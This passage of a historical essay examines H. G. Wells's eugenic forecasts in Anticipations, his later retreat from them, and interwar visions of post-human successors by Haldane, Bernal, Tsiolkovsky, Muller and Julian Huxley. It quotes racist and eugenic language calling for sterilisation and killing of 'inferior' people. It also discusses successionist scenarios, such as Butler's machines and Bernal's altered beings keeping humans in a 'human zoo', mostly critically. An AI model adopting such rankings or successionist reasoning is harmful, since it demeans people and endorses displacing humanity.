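Butler's story fits this reading less well than his wording does. In an essay for HKW, a Berlin arts centre, Chude-Sokei writes that Butler's machines would inevitably kill their masters once they became self-aware. But Cellarius predicts that the machines will treat us kindly, and the only killing he proposes is of machines by humans. His machines also have no desires, whereas rebelling slaves want their freedom. In some ways the machines are more like the settlers: newcomers who multiply quickly, make the older inhabitants dependent on them and rule them supposedly for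 their own good. Chude-Sokei may be right that slavery and empire shaped how Butler imagined machines. It is harder to show that Butler meant the machines to stand for colonised people, and the explanations he gave in 1872 do not mention them.

Whatever Butler intended, he changed the older argument that higher peoples displace lower ones and humanity gains. He kept the ranking and the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but put machines at the top and all humans below them, including the settlers who read The Press. He dropped the extinction, since humans would survive in captivity. Reade could be calm about extermination because he expected his own side to win, but Cellarius expects his to lose. Cellarius grants that the machines will be stronger and morally better than we are, but still thinks that any "well-wisher of his species" should destroy them.

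## What did H. G. Wells propose for the people he thought inferior?

H. G. Wells expected the rulers of the future to stop most of the people he thought inferior from having children, and to kill some of them. He made this forecast in *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (Wells, 1901), a book of predictions about the twentieth century that starts with motor traffic and ends with religion, morals and government. He was already famous for *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds* when he published it.

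Wells thought that a new class of capable, scientifically minded people, which he called the New Republic, would control world affairs before the century ended. Below them he placed the "People of the Abyss", the poor for whom an efficient, mechanised society would have no use. He included the "multiplying rejected" of the white and yellow civilisations and "a vast proportion of the black and brown races". In the last chapter he imagined these hundreds of millions asking the New Republic what it would do with them, and he tried to answer from the beliefs he expected its members to hold.

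### From Malthus to a new morality

Wells begins with religion. He says the New Republicans will believe in a God about whom they claim to know nothing except that the universe has a purpose. Anyone with this faith must believe "in the final rightness of all being", and so cannot accept Huxley's view that moral progress means resisting the struggle for existence. Wells replies that only an agnostic can set his conscience against the universe. "If the universe is non-ethical by our present standards," he writes, "we must reconsider these standards".

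Wells then explains why he thinks the old standards have already collapsed. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, had argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Wells took this to mean that no plan for a better society could work until somebody dealt with the number of births. Malthus also helped lead Darwin and Wallace to the idea of natural selection, which Wells thought had destroyed the belief in human equality "quietly but entirely". In his view, people are superior and inferior to one another on countless points. He concludes that whole masses of people are "inferior in their claim upon the future" and that the New Republic cannot trust them with power. He writes that to treat them as equals is "to sink to their level", and that anyone who protects them will be "swamped in their fecundity".

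Finally, Wells reads a purpose into the struggle. The New Republicans will see life as a contest in which living things try to grow and multiply, and they will look no further for God's intentions. They will not think even an exterminated creature wasted, because it helped shape the survivors: "the slain builds up the slayer". Winwood Reade offered much the same consolation thirty years earlier. The new morality will therefore encourage the breeding of what is "fine and efficient and beautiful in humanity" and check the breeding of "base and servile types". Nature did this by killing the weak, and Wells thinks that people must sometimes still kill them.

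The argument does not justify its move from individuals to masses. If people are better and worse than one another on countless points, there may be no single scale on which to rank two neighbours, let alone two populations. Wells himself made almost the same objection two years later.

Wells's appeal to nature also conflicts with his complaint that the People of the Abyss have too many children and their betters too few. If life is a contest to multiply, the People of the Abyss are winning it. To call them inferior, he needs a standard from outside the contest, and he supplies one when he speaks of clear minds, strong bodies and growing knowledge. He then wants the state to interfere with nature for the sake of what he values. Huxley had also recommended interfering, but on behalf of the weak. Wells therefore disagrees with Huxley only about what is worth protecting, and his claim to have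 the universe on his side adds nothing to his case.

### The means

Most of the measures Wells foresees concern births. The New Republic will let knowledge of contraception spread freely, because he thinks most "undesirable" people want sex and not children and are "quite willing to die out" with a little encouragement. He considers sex without offspring about as morally important as golf. The state will also make children expensive. Parents will have to support them before paying any other debt, even the rent, and nobody will be able to profit from a child. Officials will clear the slums where the poor "drift to multiply", and land laws will keep "the black or yellow or mean-white squatter on the move".

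Other measures involve killing. A small minority, among them people with hereditary diseases or mental disorders and people who crave alcohol, will live "only on sufferance", provided they have no children. Wells sees no reason to suppose that the rulers "will hesitate to kill when that sufferance is abused". They will also execute criminals whose whole conduct shows them unfit for a free life, and will treat insanity as a further reason to execute them. He thinks this kinder than long imprisonment, and says the executioners will use an opiate so that nobody suffers. The New Republicans will praise the suicide of "incurably melancholy or diseased or helpless persons" as an act of duty.

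In the most sweeping passage, Wells asks readers to imagine a world that keeps about half of each generation from having children, by restraint or by temptation. He has little doubt that the rulers will plan and achieve this. He calls it "this euthanasia of the weak and sensual", meaning that family lines end because people have no children. Michael Coren, a hostile biographer, quotes the phrase in *And the inferior swarms will have to die*, an extract from his book in The Independent, and concludes that everyone who did not fit Wells's scheme "would be put to death", but Wells confines killing to much smaller groups.

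Those groups have no clear boundaries, however. Wells trusts doctors to define the hereditary conditions and says only that the rulers will "consider" a criminal "carefully" before they condemn him. He mentions no court, no appeal and no way of removing rulers who abuse the power. He says the rulers will have "little pity and less benevolence" for a multitude of people whose faults include being "feeble, ugly, inefficient". A person in that multitude could reasonably have worried about being killed too.

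Wells wanted the state to help the poor, whereas textbook social Darwinists would leave them to compete unaided. He rejected "laissez faire", or leaving the market alone, as a superstition. In his forecast, the state is the "reserve guardian of all children" and must bring each child up to "the full height of its possibilities", taking over from parents who fail. It also pays teachers properly, taxes large fortunes heavily, and treats gamblers and speculators as thieves. Wells said that the New Republic's generosity to every child it allowed to be born was one reason for limiting births.

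### "Certainly not as races at all"

Near the end of the chapter Wells asks how the New Republic will treat "the inferior races", and he names black people, "the yellow man" and the Jews. He answers, "Certainly not as races at all." He describes a world state with a common language that will admit anyone, "white, black, red, or brown", who is efficient enough, and will treat the Jew "as any other man". Wells repeats several insults about Jewish looks, manners and business methods, but says each time that the same is true of many Gentiles. He sees nothing to fear in Jewish nationality. He expects Jews to marry Gentiles and to stop being a physically distinct people within a century or so, though he hopes that much of their moral tradition will survive.

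He then turns to everyone else, "those swarms of black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who do not meet the new needs of efficiency. "Well, the world is a world, not a charitable institution," he writes, and he concludes that these people "will have to go". He expects any of them who do not become healthy, energetic individuals with characters of their own to "die out and disappear". Wells (1902) kept this passage almost word for word from the magazine version in the second edition of *Anticipations*.

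In his next paragraph, Wells justifies this by saying that the world exists for something more important than happiness. God's purpose "aims not at man as an end" and only uses humanity to reach "greater issues". Wallace had justified the disappearance of peoples by the happiness of a later humanity, and Pearson by civilisation, but Wells appeals to something that may not be human at all. This makes his argument harsher, because if humanity is only a means, being human does not give the inefficient a claim to survive. It does not give the efficient one either, though Wells does not draw that conclusion here.

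Critics have often quoted the passage on race inaccurately. The Independent prints the questions about the "inferior races" without the answer that follows them, and leaves "dirty-white" out of the list of people who must go. Both omissions make the passage look more like a plan aimed only at other races. Coren also reports as Wells's opinion that the Jew has an "incurable tendency to social parasitism". Wells's discussion of Jews is still ugly, but he raises this tendency only as a possibility. He writes that if Jews have it, a state that makes parasitism impossible will remove it, and if they do not, "there is no need to abolish the Jew".

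Even with its missing words restored, the passage is hard to defend. Wells promises an impartial test and predicts that most of those who fail it will not be white. Unequal results alone do not make a test racist. A hospital that screens every newborn for sickle-cell disease will find most cases among children of African descent, and few people object, because the test detects a real illness and the doctors then treat it. Wells, however, predicts who will lack efficiency without explaining how anyone would measure it. He does not ask whether people might do badly because Europeans had taken their land or kept them out of school. In a footnote he even looks forward to Europeans settling the tropics once they have conquered malaria, and says that this will "greatly accelerate" the process he describes.

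Wells's wording also favours white people, although the rule he states is neutral between races. He describes the squatters whom the land laws keep moving as "black or yellow or mean-white", and those who have to go as black, brown, yellow and "dirty-white". White people need some further defect to be on these lists, whereas for the others he names only a colour. Wells was interpreting his rule through the racial ranking of his time, and officials who shared his expectations would probably have done the same. Even a perfectly fair test would have left half of humanity without descendants because somebody had judged them inefficient.

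### Prophecy, advice or provocation?

Modern scholars disagree about how far Wells wanted any of this. He writes most of the chapter in the future tense, describing what the New Republicans "will hold", and often adds "I imagine" or "I conceive". On one reading, he is predicting other people's morals without endorsing them.

But he predicts them with approval. He calls the morality of his own day "really very horrible" and says the new principles will start to raise the average human being again after centuries of almost no improvement. He writes that the inefficient have to go, and calls this "the whole tenor and meaning of the world, as I see it". Two years later he described "New Republicanism" as a political doctrine and invited readers to join. He was almost certainly recommending the general programme, though he may have been less committed to particular details.

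Irony is a less plausible defence. Coren rejects it because Wells repeats his point so often, and the first chapter contains better evidence against it. Wells says there that earlier forecasters had nearly always used fiction and had seldom resisted satire. He says that he will give up storytelling for "frank inquiries" and offers a "sincerely intended forecast". He did enjoy shocking people, but that doesn't mean he was insincere. The Independent quotes him as saying that he had designed the book to undermine monarchy, monogamy and respectability, and that the last paper would be "a buster".

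The argument became heated in the 1990s. In *The Intellectuals and the Masses* (1992), the critic John Carey presented Wells as a writer who despised ordinary people and longed to be rid of them, though Carey also gave a chapter to how Wells argued against himself. Coren called Wells a racist, an antisemite and a "social engineer of manic proportions". Michael Foot, a former Labour Party leader and an admirer of Wells, answered in a biography that Wells was worried about world population growth and that "no fair-minded person" could call him a racist. John Sutherland reviewed the biography in the London Review of Books in December 1995, along with a study by Patrick Parrinder, a leading Wells scholar, and letters from all three followed.

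Parrinder explained *Anticipations* as a product of its time. "Efficiency" had become a fashionable word after the defeats of the Boer War, and Wells had picked up eugenics second-hand from Galton and Pearson. This helps explain Wells's vocabulary, but it is a weaker excuse for him, because some contemporaries were appalled. Coren quotes Arthur Conan Doyle, a doctor, as calling the book "vile and villainous". Coren's quotations need some caution, since Parrinder accused him of glaring factual errors and careless writing. But Coren also reports praise from Sidney and Beatrice Webb and the novelist Arnold Bennett, which does not help his case against excusing Wells as a man of his time.

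Foot's defence fails for a different reason. A worry about population would be a reason for fewer births everywhere, but Wells wanted fewer births among people of a particular kind. Sutherland is right that readers need to separate racism from eugenics, because Wells's views on the two changed at different speeds.

According to Sutherland, Parrinder concedes that Wells was apparently willing to accept the "elimination (but not genocide)" of black and brown people. That distinction may not hold. The word "genocide" did not exist in 1901; the lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined it in the 1940s. The United Nations convention of 1948 defines it as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. The acts include measures intended to prevent births within the group, so Wells's plan does not fall outside the definition merely because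 it relies more on preventing births than on killing.

Wells's proposal might fall outside the definition of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group "as such". If the New Republic really ignored race and judged each person's efficiency, it would not be trying to destroy any race, even if some races dwindled. But the land laws count against this defence because they identify squatters by colour, and so does Wells's confidence that whole "swarms" will fail. Perhaps most accurately, he proposed to eliminate a class of people whom he defined by ability but mostly imagined in racial terms. If officials had come to treat colour as evidence of inefficiency, as Wells himself was doing, the policy would have become genocide without any change in its wording.

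### Second thoughts about breeding

Within two years, Wells began to back away from his proposals. In *Mankind in the Making*, Wells (1903) says that he used to agree entirely with the campaign against the "Rapid Multiplication of the Unfit", and that he still thinks selective breeding is the only real and permanent way to mend the world's ills. But he no longer believes that anybody knows how to do it. He says that if the whole world promised to obey a breeding committee led by Galton, the committee would soon find that it had to leave matters almost exactly as they were.

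Wells notes that a cattle breeder wants only beef or milk from a docile herd, whereas nobody wants a uniform humanity, and the qualities people do want are not simple. One face may be beautiful because two features are strongly marked, and another because of a delicate ratio between two others. If two such people have children, the children may inherit an ugly excess of one feature. He compares this to joining half of one long sum to half of another, which need not give 500 even if each original sum did. Health is similar, since a heart that suits a powerful body might burst the vessels of a slighter one. He thinks marrying able people to one another may likewise produce mediocre children.

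This reasoning undermines Wells's earlier list of people he was ready to see killed. In *Anticipations* he had included those with an incurable craving for drink, and had praised a book on alcoholism by the doctor Archdall Reid. Now he doubts that anyone inherits such a craving. Reid had argued that the peoples who have had alcohol longest are the most sober because drink has killed off those who could not resist it. Wells replies that these peoples have also lived longest in towns, which change habits in many other ways. He adds that if householders piled loose bricks on their parapets, people would in time evolve thicker skulls, but nobody would think this a sensible way to get them.

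He is also no longer confident in his judgments about the insane and criminals. He argues that "madness" covers many conditions, only some of them hereditary. A criminal may be a bold person in a bad position, and Wells says he would rather trust the future to "the wicked" than to "the mean". He attacks the researchers who measured prisoners' ears and thumbs to find a criminal type, complaining that they encourage people to see a convict as "another sort of animal" that they would gladly exterminate. Wells had come rather close to that attitude himself in *Anticipations*.

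He kept the aim, however, and left the state some powers. If doctors can show that parents inevitably pass on a painful and disastrous disease, he thinks having children while suffering from it should rank as the worst of crimes, and he doubts that sane people would object to any deterrent "short of torture". In other cases, he says, the state must wait until the science is "proved and proved again up to the hilt", but people may use private persuasion before then. In a footnote he copies a newspaper report of the wedding of a deaf couple at Saffron Walden and says that a New Republican would try to discourage "this sort of thing". He leaves marriage between races to individual experiment because he thinks there is no science to guide a policy.

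In 1903 Wells objected to compulsory breeding mainly because too little was known about heredity. That objection was decisive given the state of genetics at the time, but it would no longer hold once knowledge improved. Wells acknowledged this, and expected people to favour applying the knowledge at once if it ever became certain. He did not say that people have a right to children whatever the science shows. Parrinder makes a similar criticism, though he thinks Wells's writings on eugenics mostly did good by turning people against Galton.

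In 1904 Galton read a paper on eugenics to the Sociological Society in London. Wells replied that nature's way had always been "to slay the hindmost", and that the only alternative was to prevent those who would become the hindmost from being born. He said improvement lay in "the sterilisation of failures and not in the selection of successes for breeding". In the London Review of Books, Sutherland called this a "smoking gun", describing it as a note meant only for Galton that showed Wells was harsher in private than in public. Parrinder pointed out that Wells had made the comment at a public meeting and that it was published with Galton's paper in 1905.

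That correction removes the secrecy but doesn't change the words. Parrinder reads them as a call for research on a question about which Wells had many qualms, and he notes that a reviewer in *Nature* in 1905 spoke of Wells's "distrust of eugenics". Wells distrusted Galton's version, which encouraged gifted people to have children. In 1903 he had written that nature kills the worst rather than pairing the best, and that cattle breeders must also kill undesirable animals or stop them breeding. In the terms of the time, he was sceptical of positive eugenics but saw promise in negative eugenics.

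### Utopia and the United States

Wells is far more humane in *A Modern Utopia* (1905), which describes an ideal world state with "no killing, no lethal chambers". Parrinder rightly quotes these words as evidence of a change of heart, although Wells immediately makes an exception for babies born severely deformed or diseased. The state sends habitual offenders to guarded islands for life after a third crime, or after about a seventh episode of drunkenness, and makes sure that they have no children. Sutherland takes this to mean sterilisation and jokes about castration. Wells seems to have meant confinement, since he suggests that the state may need separate islands for men and women.

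The chapter on race is the clearest retraction of *Anticipations*. Wells attacks the belief in superior races and foresees people of every colour mixing and marrying freely. Sutherland, who is no admirer, thinks Martin Luther King could have quoted most of it without embarrassment. In *H. G. Wells, British Patriot in Search of a World State* (1950), the historian Edward Mead Earle praised it as "an exceedingly effective answer" to ideas of racial and national superiority.

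In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells argues that the only logical thing to do with a race inferior in every respect would be to exterminate it. He lists methods that empires had used, including plain murder by the English in Tasmania, and concludes that Utopia would choose the gentlest. It would apply its ordinary marriage laws and minimum wage to everyone, and any members of the race who proved fit would survive. Only then does he ask whether such a race exists, and he answers that it does not. He had given up the factual claim that made his 1901 argument dangerous to particular peoples, but he had kept the principle that inferior people forfeit a place in the future, so a reader who still believed in inferior races could have accepted all of his logic.

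The following year Wells visited the United States. In *The Tragedy of Color*, a chapter of *The Future in America* (1906), he condemns segregation and describes a lynching in Springfield, Missouri, after which Sunday-school children searched the ashes for souvenirs. He mocks a magazine writer who had spent a few weeks in the slums of Khartoum and decided that Africans could never build a civilisation. Wells sums up the reasoning as "He never had, therefore he never could" and adds that the English had once said such things about the Irish. In *Anticipations*, he had relied on a similar inference from how people were living in 1901 to what their descendants could become.

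Wells also reversed his views on colonial land and law. In 1901 he had expected wise rulers to keep black squatters on the move. He later wrote of the "brutal and stupid aggressions" of white settlers in South Africa and asked how much legal injustice the Zulus of Natal must have suffered before they rebelled. Over lunch in Boston he urged Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who ran the Tuskegee Institute, to "repudiate separation". Washington thought Black Americans would have to build their own institutions because white people would not let them share theirs. Wells admitted he could talk lightly of destroying a prejudice that Washington had to live under.

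Wells's sympathy for Black Americans was real, and he no longer wanted anyone to disappear, but he still described peoples by their supposed characters. He writes that most Black Americans "seem to be fairly content with their inferiority", and that the educated know they are "not exceptionally brilliant nor clever people". He praises Black Americans for their gentleness, song and patience, and most pities people of mixed descent who look nearly white. He also accuses Russian Jews of preying on Black people in the Carolinas.

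### The 1930s and the rights of man

Wells's attitude to Jews changed least. In 1901 he welcomed them as individuals and looked forward to the end of Jews as a distinct people. In 1936, as Earle records in a footnote, he called National Socialism "essentially Jewish in spirit and origin", because he traced its nationalism to the Old Testament. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in 1939 that Wells predicted in his new book, *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, worsening troubles for the Jews "until they are prepared to assimilate and abandon the chosen people idea". This was callous and also bad analysis, because Jews were already fleeing Germany and the Nazis persecuted assimilated Jews along with the rest.

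Wells did not sympathise with the Nazis. Foot points out that the same book describes their creed as the most urgent challenge the human mind would have to face, and that after war broke out Wells led a protest because the British government had suppressed evidence of the persecution of the Jews. Coren repeats the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge's claim that Wells had drawn on the racial theorist Houston Stewart Chamberlain before he wrote *Anticipations*. That claim rests on one man's late recollection, and Wells had denounced Chamberlain in print during the First World War. Wells opposed every nationalism, including Jewish nationalism, and seems not to have seen that a people under attack might need one.

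In October 1939 he began a public campaign for a declaration of human rights, which he and a committee redrafted over the following months. The version he published in 1940 promised food and medical care to everyone, whatever their race or colour. It also forbade the state to sterilise anyone without their free consent. Wells still wanted a world government and still had little faith in ordinary voters. But this clause went further than his doubts of 1903, because it ruled out compulsory sterilisation even if scientists became certain about heredity.

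## How did breeding better humans lead to imagining something beyond humans?

H. G. Wells wanted to control which people had children, but he also imagined what might come after humans. Between the two world wars, several scientists, some of them his friends, proposed ways to produce a higher kind of being. Most of them still relied on breeding, but with laboratory techniques instead of arranged marriages. The physicist J. D. Bernal thought that method was too slow and wanted to rebuild the human body with machinery.

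### Wells's successors

In Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds that humanity has split into two species. The childlike Eloi live idly above ground. The ape-like Morlocks tend machines underground and come up at night to hunt the Eloi for food. The traveller concludes that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from the workers who served them.

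*Eugenics Rides a Time Machine*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, presents H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* as a "eugenics tract". Its best evidence is that the economist Irving Fisher cited Wells when he warned fellow eugenicists that humanity might become the prey of "some less degenerate animal". That shows only that a eugenicist could find Wells useful. Fisher may also have had another story in mind, since the Morlocks descend from humans too. In the novel, both species declined because of the division between classes and the easy life it gave the rich, not because the wrong people had too many children. A society could prevent that decline by ending the division. The novel and eugenics do have one idea in common, that people weaken when nothing tests them.

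In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians invade England because their own planet is cooling, and they regard humans as lower animals. The narrator says that Europeans wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years, and asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy as to complain" if the Martians do the same. Wells still counted the Tasmanians among the "inferior races", and he repeated the false claim that none were left. But his comparison undermines the "dying race" doctrine, because anyone who thought a higher people could rightly clear Tasmania had no grounds to deny that a higher species could rightly clear England.

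The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* are also a guess about our own future. The narrator suspects that they descend from creatures like us, whose brains and hands grew while the rest of the body withered, and who now put on machines as we put on clothes. No breeding programme produced them. The character who sounds most like a eugenicist is a soldier. He plans to survive underground with a band of strong, healthy people and thinks the useless ought to die. The narrator admires him for a few hours, until he sees that the man would rather drink champagne and play cards than dig. Bacteria eventually kill the Martians, who have no resistance to them. Their fate fits Thomas Huxley's point that the "fittest" need not be the best.

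Wells was more hopeful in *The Discovery of the Future* (1902), a lecture to the Royal Institution in London. He argued that scientists could work out the broad course of the future much as geologists had worked out the distant past. He compared this to predicting the shape of a heap of sand tipped from a cart without knowing where each grain will land. He also criticised the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had expected society to settle into a final, stable order. According to Wells, Comte placed humanity above everything only because he could imagine nothing higher. People who had grown up with Darwin's ideas knew that life had climbed from the "intertidal slime" to human beings, and had no reason to think it would stop there. Wells called the fact that "man is not final" the great disturbing discovery of science.

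Wells admitted that he had no idea what would come after humans. For the nearer future he expected a world state and "a deliberate improvement of the blood and character of the race". Eugenics was therefore part of the future he thought he could foresee, but the beings who will one day "laugh and reach out their hands amid the stars" were not. They might come from breeding or from unaided evolution, since the lecture's argument requires only that humans are a stage in something longer.

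Wells's argument is weakest where it infers future progress from past progress. He asked why the "rising curve" should not rise faster, though his own first novel had described humanity's decline. He conceded that he had no scientific grounds for ruling out a plague, a collision in space or the death of the sun, and that he did so on faith. Following the scholar Christopher Coenen, Thomas (2024) explains the appeal of such faith in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. On this account, Darwin had taken away humanity's special place in creation, and people could recover some dignity by thinking of themselves as part of an immense development still under way.

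### Haldane and the laboratory child

By the 1920s Wells seemed old-fashioned to younger scientists. The Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, called him "a generation behind the time", because Wells had formed his ideas when physics and chemistry were the leading sciences, and biology had since replaced them. Haldane first read the paper to a university society, the Heretics, in February 1923. He began with Samuel Butler's "horrible vision" of humans as parasites on their machines, but spent most of the paper on what biologists might do to humans.

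Haldane had no patience with the "eugenic official" of popular forecasts, a mixture of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer" who would send people to mate with partners that a medical board had picked. *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, a socialist review from 1925, reported that Haldane gave the eugenist "short shrift". This is only half right, because he predicts in the same passage that the eugenist's aims will succeed by other means.

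The other means is ectogenesis, or growing embryos outside the body. Haldane describes it in an imaginary essay that a "rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years later. In the student's history, two scientists produce the first such child in 1951. Technicians learn to remove a woman's ovary and keep it alive in fluid for up to twenty years. It produces an egg every month, and they can fertilise nine in ten and grow the embryos for nine months. One woman could therefore have more than two hundred children, and a small number of people could be the parents of the whole next generation. By the student's time, fewer than 30 per cent of children in Britain are "born of woman". He reports startling gains from choosing the parents carefully, including more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. He adds that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed, because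 the "less desirable members of the population" were having more children.

That last phrase belongs to the student, and a critic should not quote it as Haldane's own opinion. But in his own voice Haldane calls the scheme "neither impossible nor improbable" and looks forward to changing the national character by selective breeding as quickly as people now change institutions. He pictures election posters that promise more musicians, more girls or "a prehensile tail for your great-grandchildren". The tail is a joke, but the point is serious. Breeders had already altered animal species enormously, and he saw no reason why they could not alter ours.

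Haldane's people lose much less than Wells's People of the Abyss. Those not selected as parents have no descendants, but they can still love whom they please, and women can nurse and raise children who are not biologically theirs. Haldane thought the technique would be "intolerable" under the existing relations between classes and sexes, and hoped it would force people to reform them. Thomas says that Haldane and Bernal assumed scientific progress must bring moral progress. This is a little unfair to Haldane, who thought that science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them, and said that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers. He was still too optimistic about how this pressure would work. His chief example was the First World War, which he thought had pushed nations towards a world government.

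A few years later, in his story "The Last Judgment" (1927), Haldane imagined people breeding a new species that can live on Venus. The humans who stay on Earth die when the Moon breaks up.

### Bernal and the mechanical body

J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), found eugenics too modest. He accepted that eugenists might in time produce "beautiful, healthy and long-lived men and women", but said "they do not touch the alteration of the species", because they could only bring out what human heredity already contained. To go further, scientists would have to change either the hereditary material itself, which Bernal called Haldane's favourite method, or the living body. He thought the first might even produce new species, as breeders had produced strange dogs and goldfish. But he expected it to be slow and, in the end, "limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood",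 so he turned from breeding to engineering.

Like Butler in his essay on machines as limbs, Bernal thought of tools and clothes as additions to the body. So far they had all stayed outside the skin, and he thought the decisive step would be to put them inside. He also believed that machines and chemistry had made much of the body useless, and that the brain was the part that mattered. A civilised worker's limbs, he wrote, are "mere parasites" that take nine-tenths of the energy in his food and need exercise as well.

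Bernal imagines this starting when an eminent physiologist breaks his neck or wears out his organs and has to choose between losing his body and losing his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive in circulating blood and connect its nerves to instruments. Once this works, it becomes the normal end to an ordinary life. A person spends 60 to 120 years in a "larval" stage, free for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergoes a long and unpleasant operation. Afterwards the brain sits in a short, rigid cylinder with an artificial heart and lungs, sees through periscopes and telescopes, and works through limbs like a crustacean's. Bernal starts from the perfect human whom doctors and eugenists hope to make, so their goal is only the larval stage in his scheme.

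Bernal also suggested that surgeons could link brains by wire or radio so that several people thought together. The group would outlive its members as new ones replaced the old, and artificial parts would gradually replace the living cells. The heritage of humankind would dwindle to "some curious relic", and a new life would carry on, keeping "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". Bernal expected these beings to live in space, where having no organic material would be an advantage. Finally, he allowed that consciousness itself might vanish.

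Bernal's route to non-human successors differs from that of Butler's machines. His successors begin as particular people who choose to change, and he wants manufactured life to remain under control and serve humans, evolving freely only in experiments. His argument depends heavily on the claim that only thinking matters. He admits that surgery on this scale might wreck the mind, since mind and body evolved together, and he expects future people to discover that "happiness is not an end of life". A reader who disagrees about happiness has little reason to accept life in the cylinder, except to avoid dying.

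A newspaper report of December 1929, *The Man of the Future*, called Bernal's essay "briskly dogmatic and provocative". Bernal thought something like his scheme had about an even chance of happening, and in the chapter "Possibility" he asked what would become of the people who were not transformed. Evolution does not usually transform a whole population, he wrote, and more fish stayed in the sea than left it. Humanity might divide in the same way. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves, and the rest would live in comfort. Their rulers would use psychology to keep them in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If the unaltered majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late for them to act.

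Bernal acknowledges obstacles to this. Scientists depend on other people's labour and must recruit talent from every class, so they cannot easily become a separate caste. They are also emotionally conservative, and the idea of abandoning most of humanity would shock them more than anyone. But he thinks these obstacles will weaken, particularly once capitalism has given way to a Soviet state in which scientific institutions gradually become the government. Verso's *Red scientist* notes that he wrote the book before and while he was becoming a Marxist, which may explain why his revolution ends with scientific institutions governing the workers.

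He wrote that the scientists could be seen as leaving humanity behind, or as "the humanity that counts" moving on together and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". There might not be room for both groups, in which case the better organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense", until the others no longer "seriously inconvenienced" them. If the altered beings had already left for space, they could let the old mankind keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

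Self-defence is a poor excuse here, because Bernal has just said that the unaltered would be unable to resist. Inconvenience seems to be the real reason. The phrase "the humanity that counts" also removes the loss by definition, because it excludes the people who vanish. The zoo is gentler, but it is still a clear case of control successionism. Bernal forecasts these outcomes without recommending them, and he closes the chapter by asking whether people will turn away from such a future or learn to want it. But he also says that the zoo "should please both sides", which is hard to read as a warning.

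Bernal ranked people by intelligence and willingness to change rather than by race or birth. He wrote that eastern countries were rapidly catching up with the West, and he wanted science to recruit from ever wider circles. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) describes him as the leader of a group of radical scientists who were frustrated by the growing popularity of eugenics. In his book, however, he complains that the eugenists aim too low, and the people at the bottom of his own ranking could still lose their place on Earth.

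### Tsiolkovsky and the end of suffering

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight, reached a harsher conclusion out of pity. In pamphlets such as *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he argued that every atom can feel. An atom in a stone feels almost nothing, but the same atom in an animal's brain shares the animal's pleasure or pain. In his view, atoms never die and pass through many bodies over immense stretches of time, so every atom has an interest in there being no miserable creatures for it to become part of.

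From this he inferred that advanced beings are right to remove imperfect life painlessly and fill the planets with their own happy kind. He believed they had already done this throughout most of the universe but had spared the Earth as one of the rare places where life could develop afresh. He expected people on Earth to improve themselves by selective breeding while imperfect animals died out. In *Cosmic Philosophy* (1935) he answered the charge of cruelty by arguing that animals would otherwise go on tormenting one another for billions of years.

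Tsiolkovsky judged beings by whether they suffered and how perfect they were, so his argument threatens every imperfect species, including ours. Its foundation is very weak, because nobody has evidence that atoms feel anything. Even if they did, an atom carries no memory from one body to the next, so a fox removed painlessly gains nothing when its atoms later become part of a happier creature. The remaining claim, that a world of contented beings is better than a world with suffering in it, might justify helping the animals. To justify replacing them, he would also have to show that most of their lives are not worth living.

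### Muller, Huxley and the return to breeding

Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, was a fierce critic of his country's eugenics movement. He told an international eugenics congress in New York in 1932 that eugenics could achieve nothing in an unequal society, because nobody in such a society could separate inherited ability from the advantages of money. He then went to work in the Soviet Union, which he hoped would remove those inequalities.

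In *Out of the Night* (1935) Muller proposed that women could choose artificial insemination with sperm from outstanding men. One man could father thousands of children this way. Muller thought that within a century or two most people might have the natural gifts of men like Lenin, Newton, Beethoven and Marx. He sent the plan to Stalin in 1936, and Stalin disliked it. Muller left the Soviet Union the following year, as officials there turned against genetics.

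Muller's scheme does not require anyone to be childless, and husbands would raise children fathered by great men as their own. But almost everybody is deficient by Newton's standard, and the famous people Muller named were all men. Wells's 1903 doubt about pairing able people also applies to the scheme. A child gets only half its genes from its father, so if genius depends on a rare combination of genes, the child will usually not inherit the whole combination.

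The biologist Julian Huxley, grandson of Thomas Huxley, had written a popular survey, *The science of life*, with Wells and Wells's son. *The science of life* called eugenics "an impracticable idea" for the present, but suggested that people might one day do with their own species whatever they can do with wheat and maize. In his 1936 Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society, Huxley predicted that eugenics would become part of the religion of the future. Like Muller, he argued that society must first give people more equal conditions, because until then nobody could tell how far class differences were hereditary. He had recently attacked Nazi racial theory in *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist Alfred Haddon.

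One passage of the lecture has hurt Huxley's reputation. It mentions limiting poor people's access to relief and hospital treatment, and treating long unemployment as a ground for sterilisation. He presented these as the crude remedies left to eugenicists while the class system lasted, and used them to argue for changing it. Critics sometimes quote the passage without that condition. Even as a stopgap, though, requiring the unemployed to stop having children in order to eat would be coercion by any ordinary standard. The University of Fribourg has published an article that is hostile to transhumanism but describes Huxley as an outspoken anti-racist who opposed every form of political coercion. Judging by the lecture, the claim about coercion is too generous.

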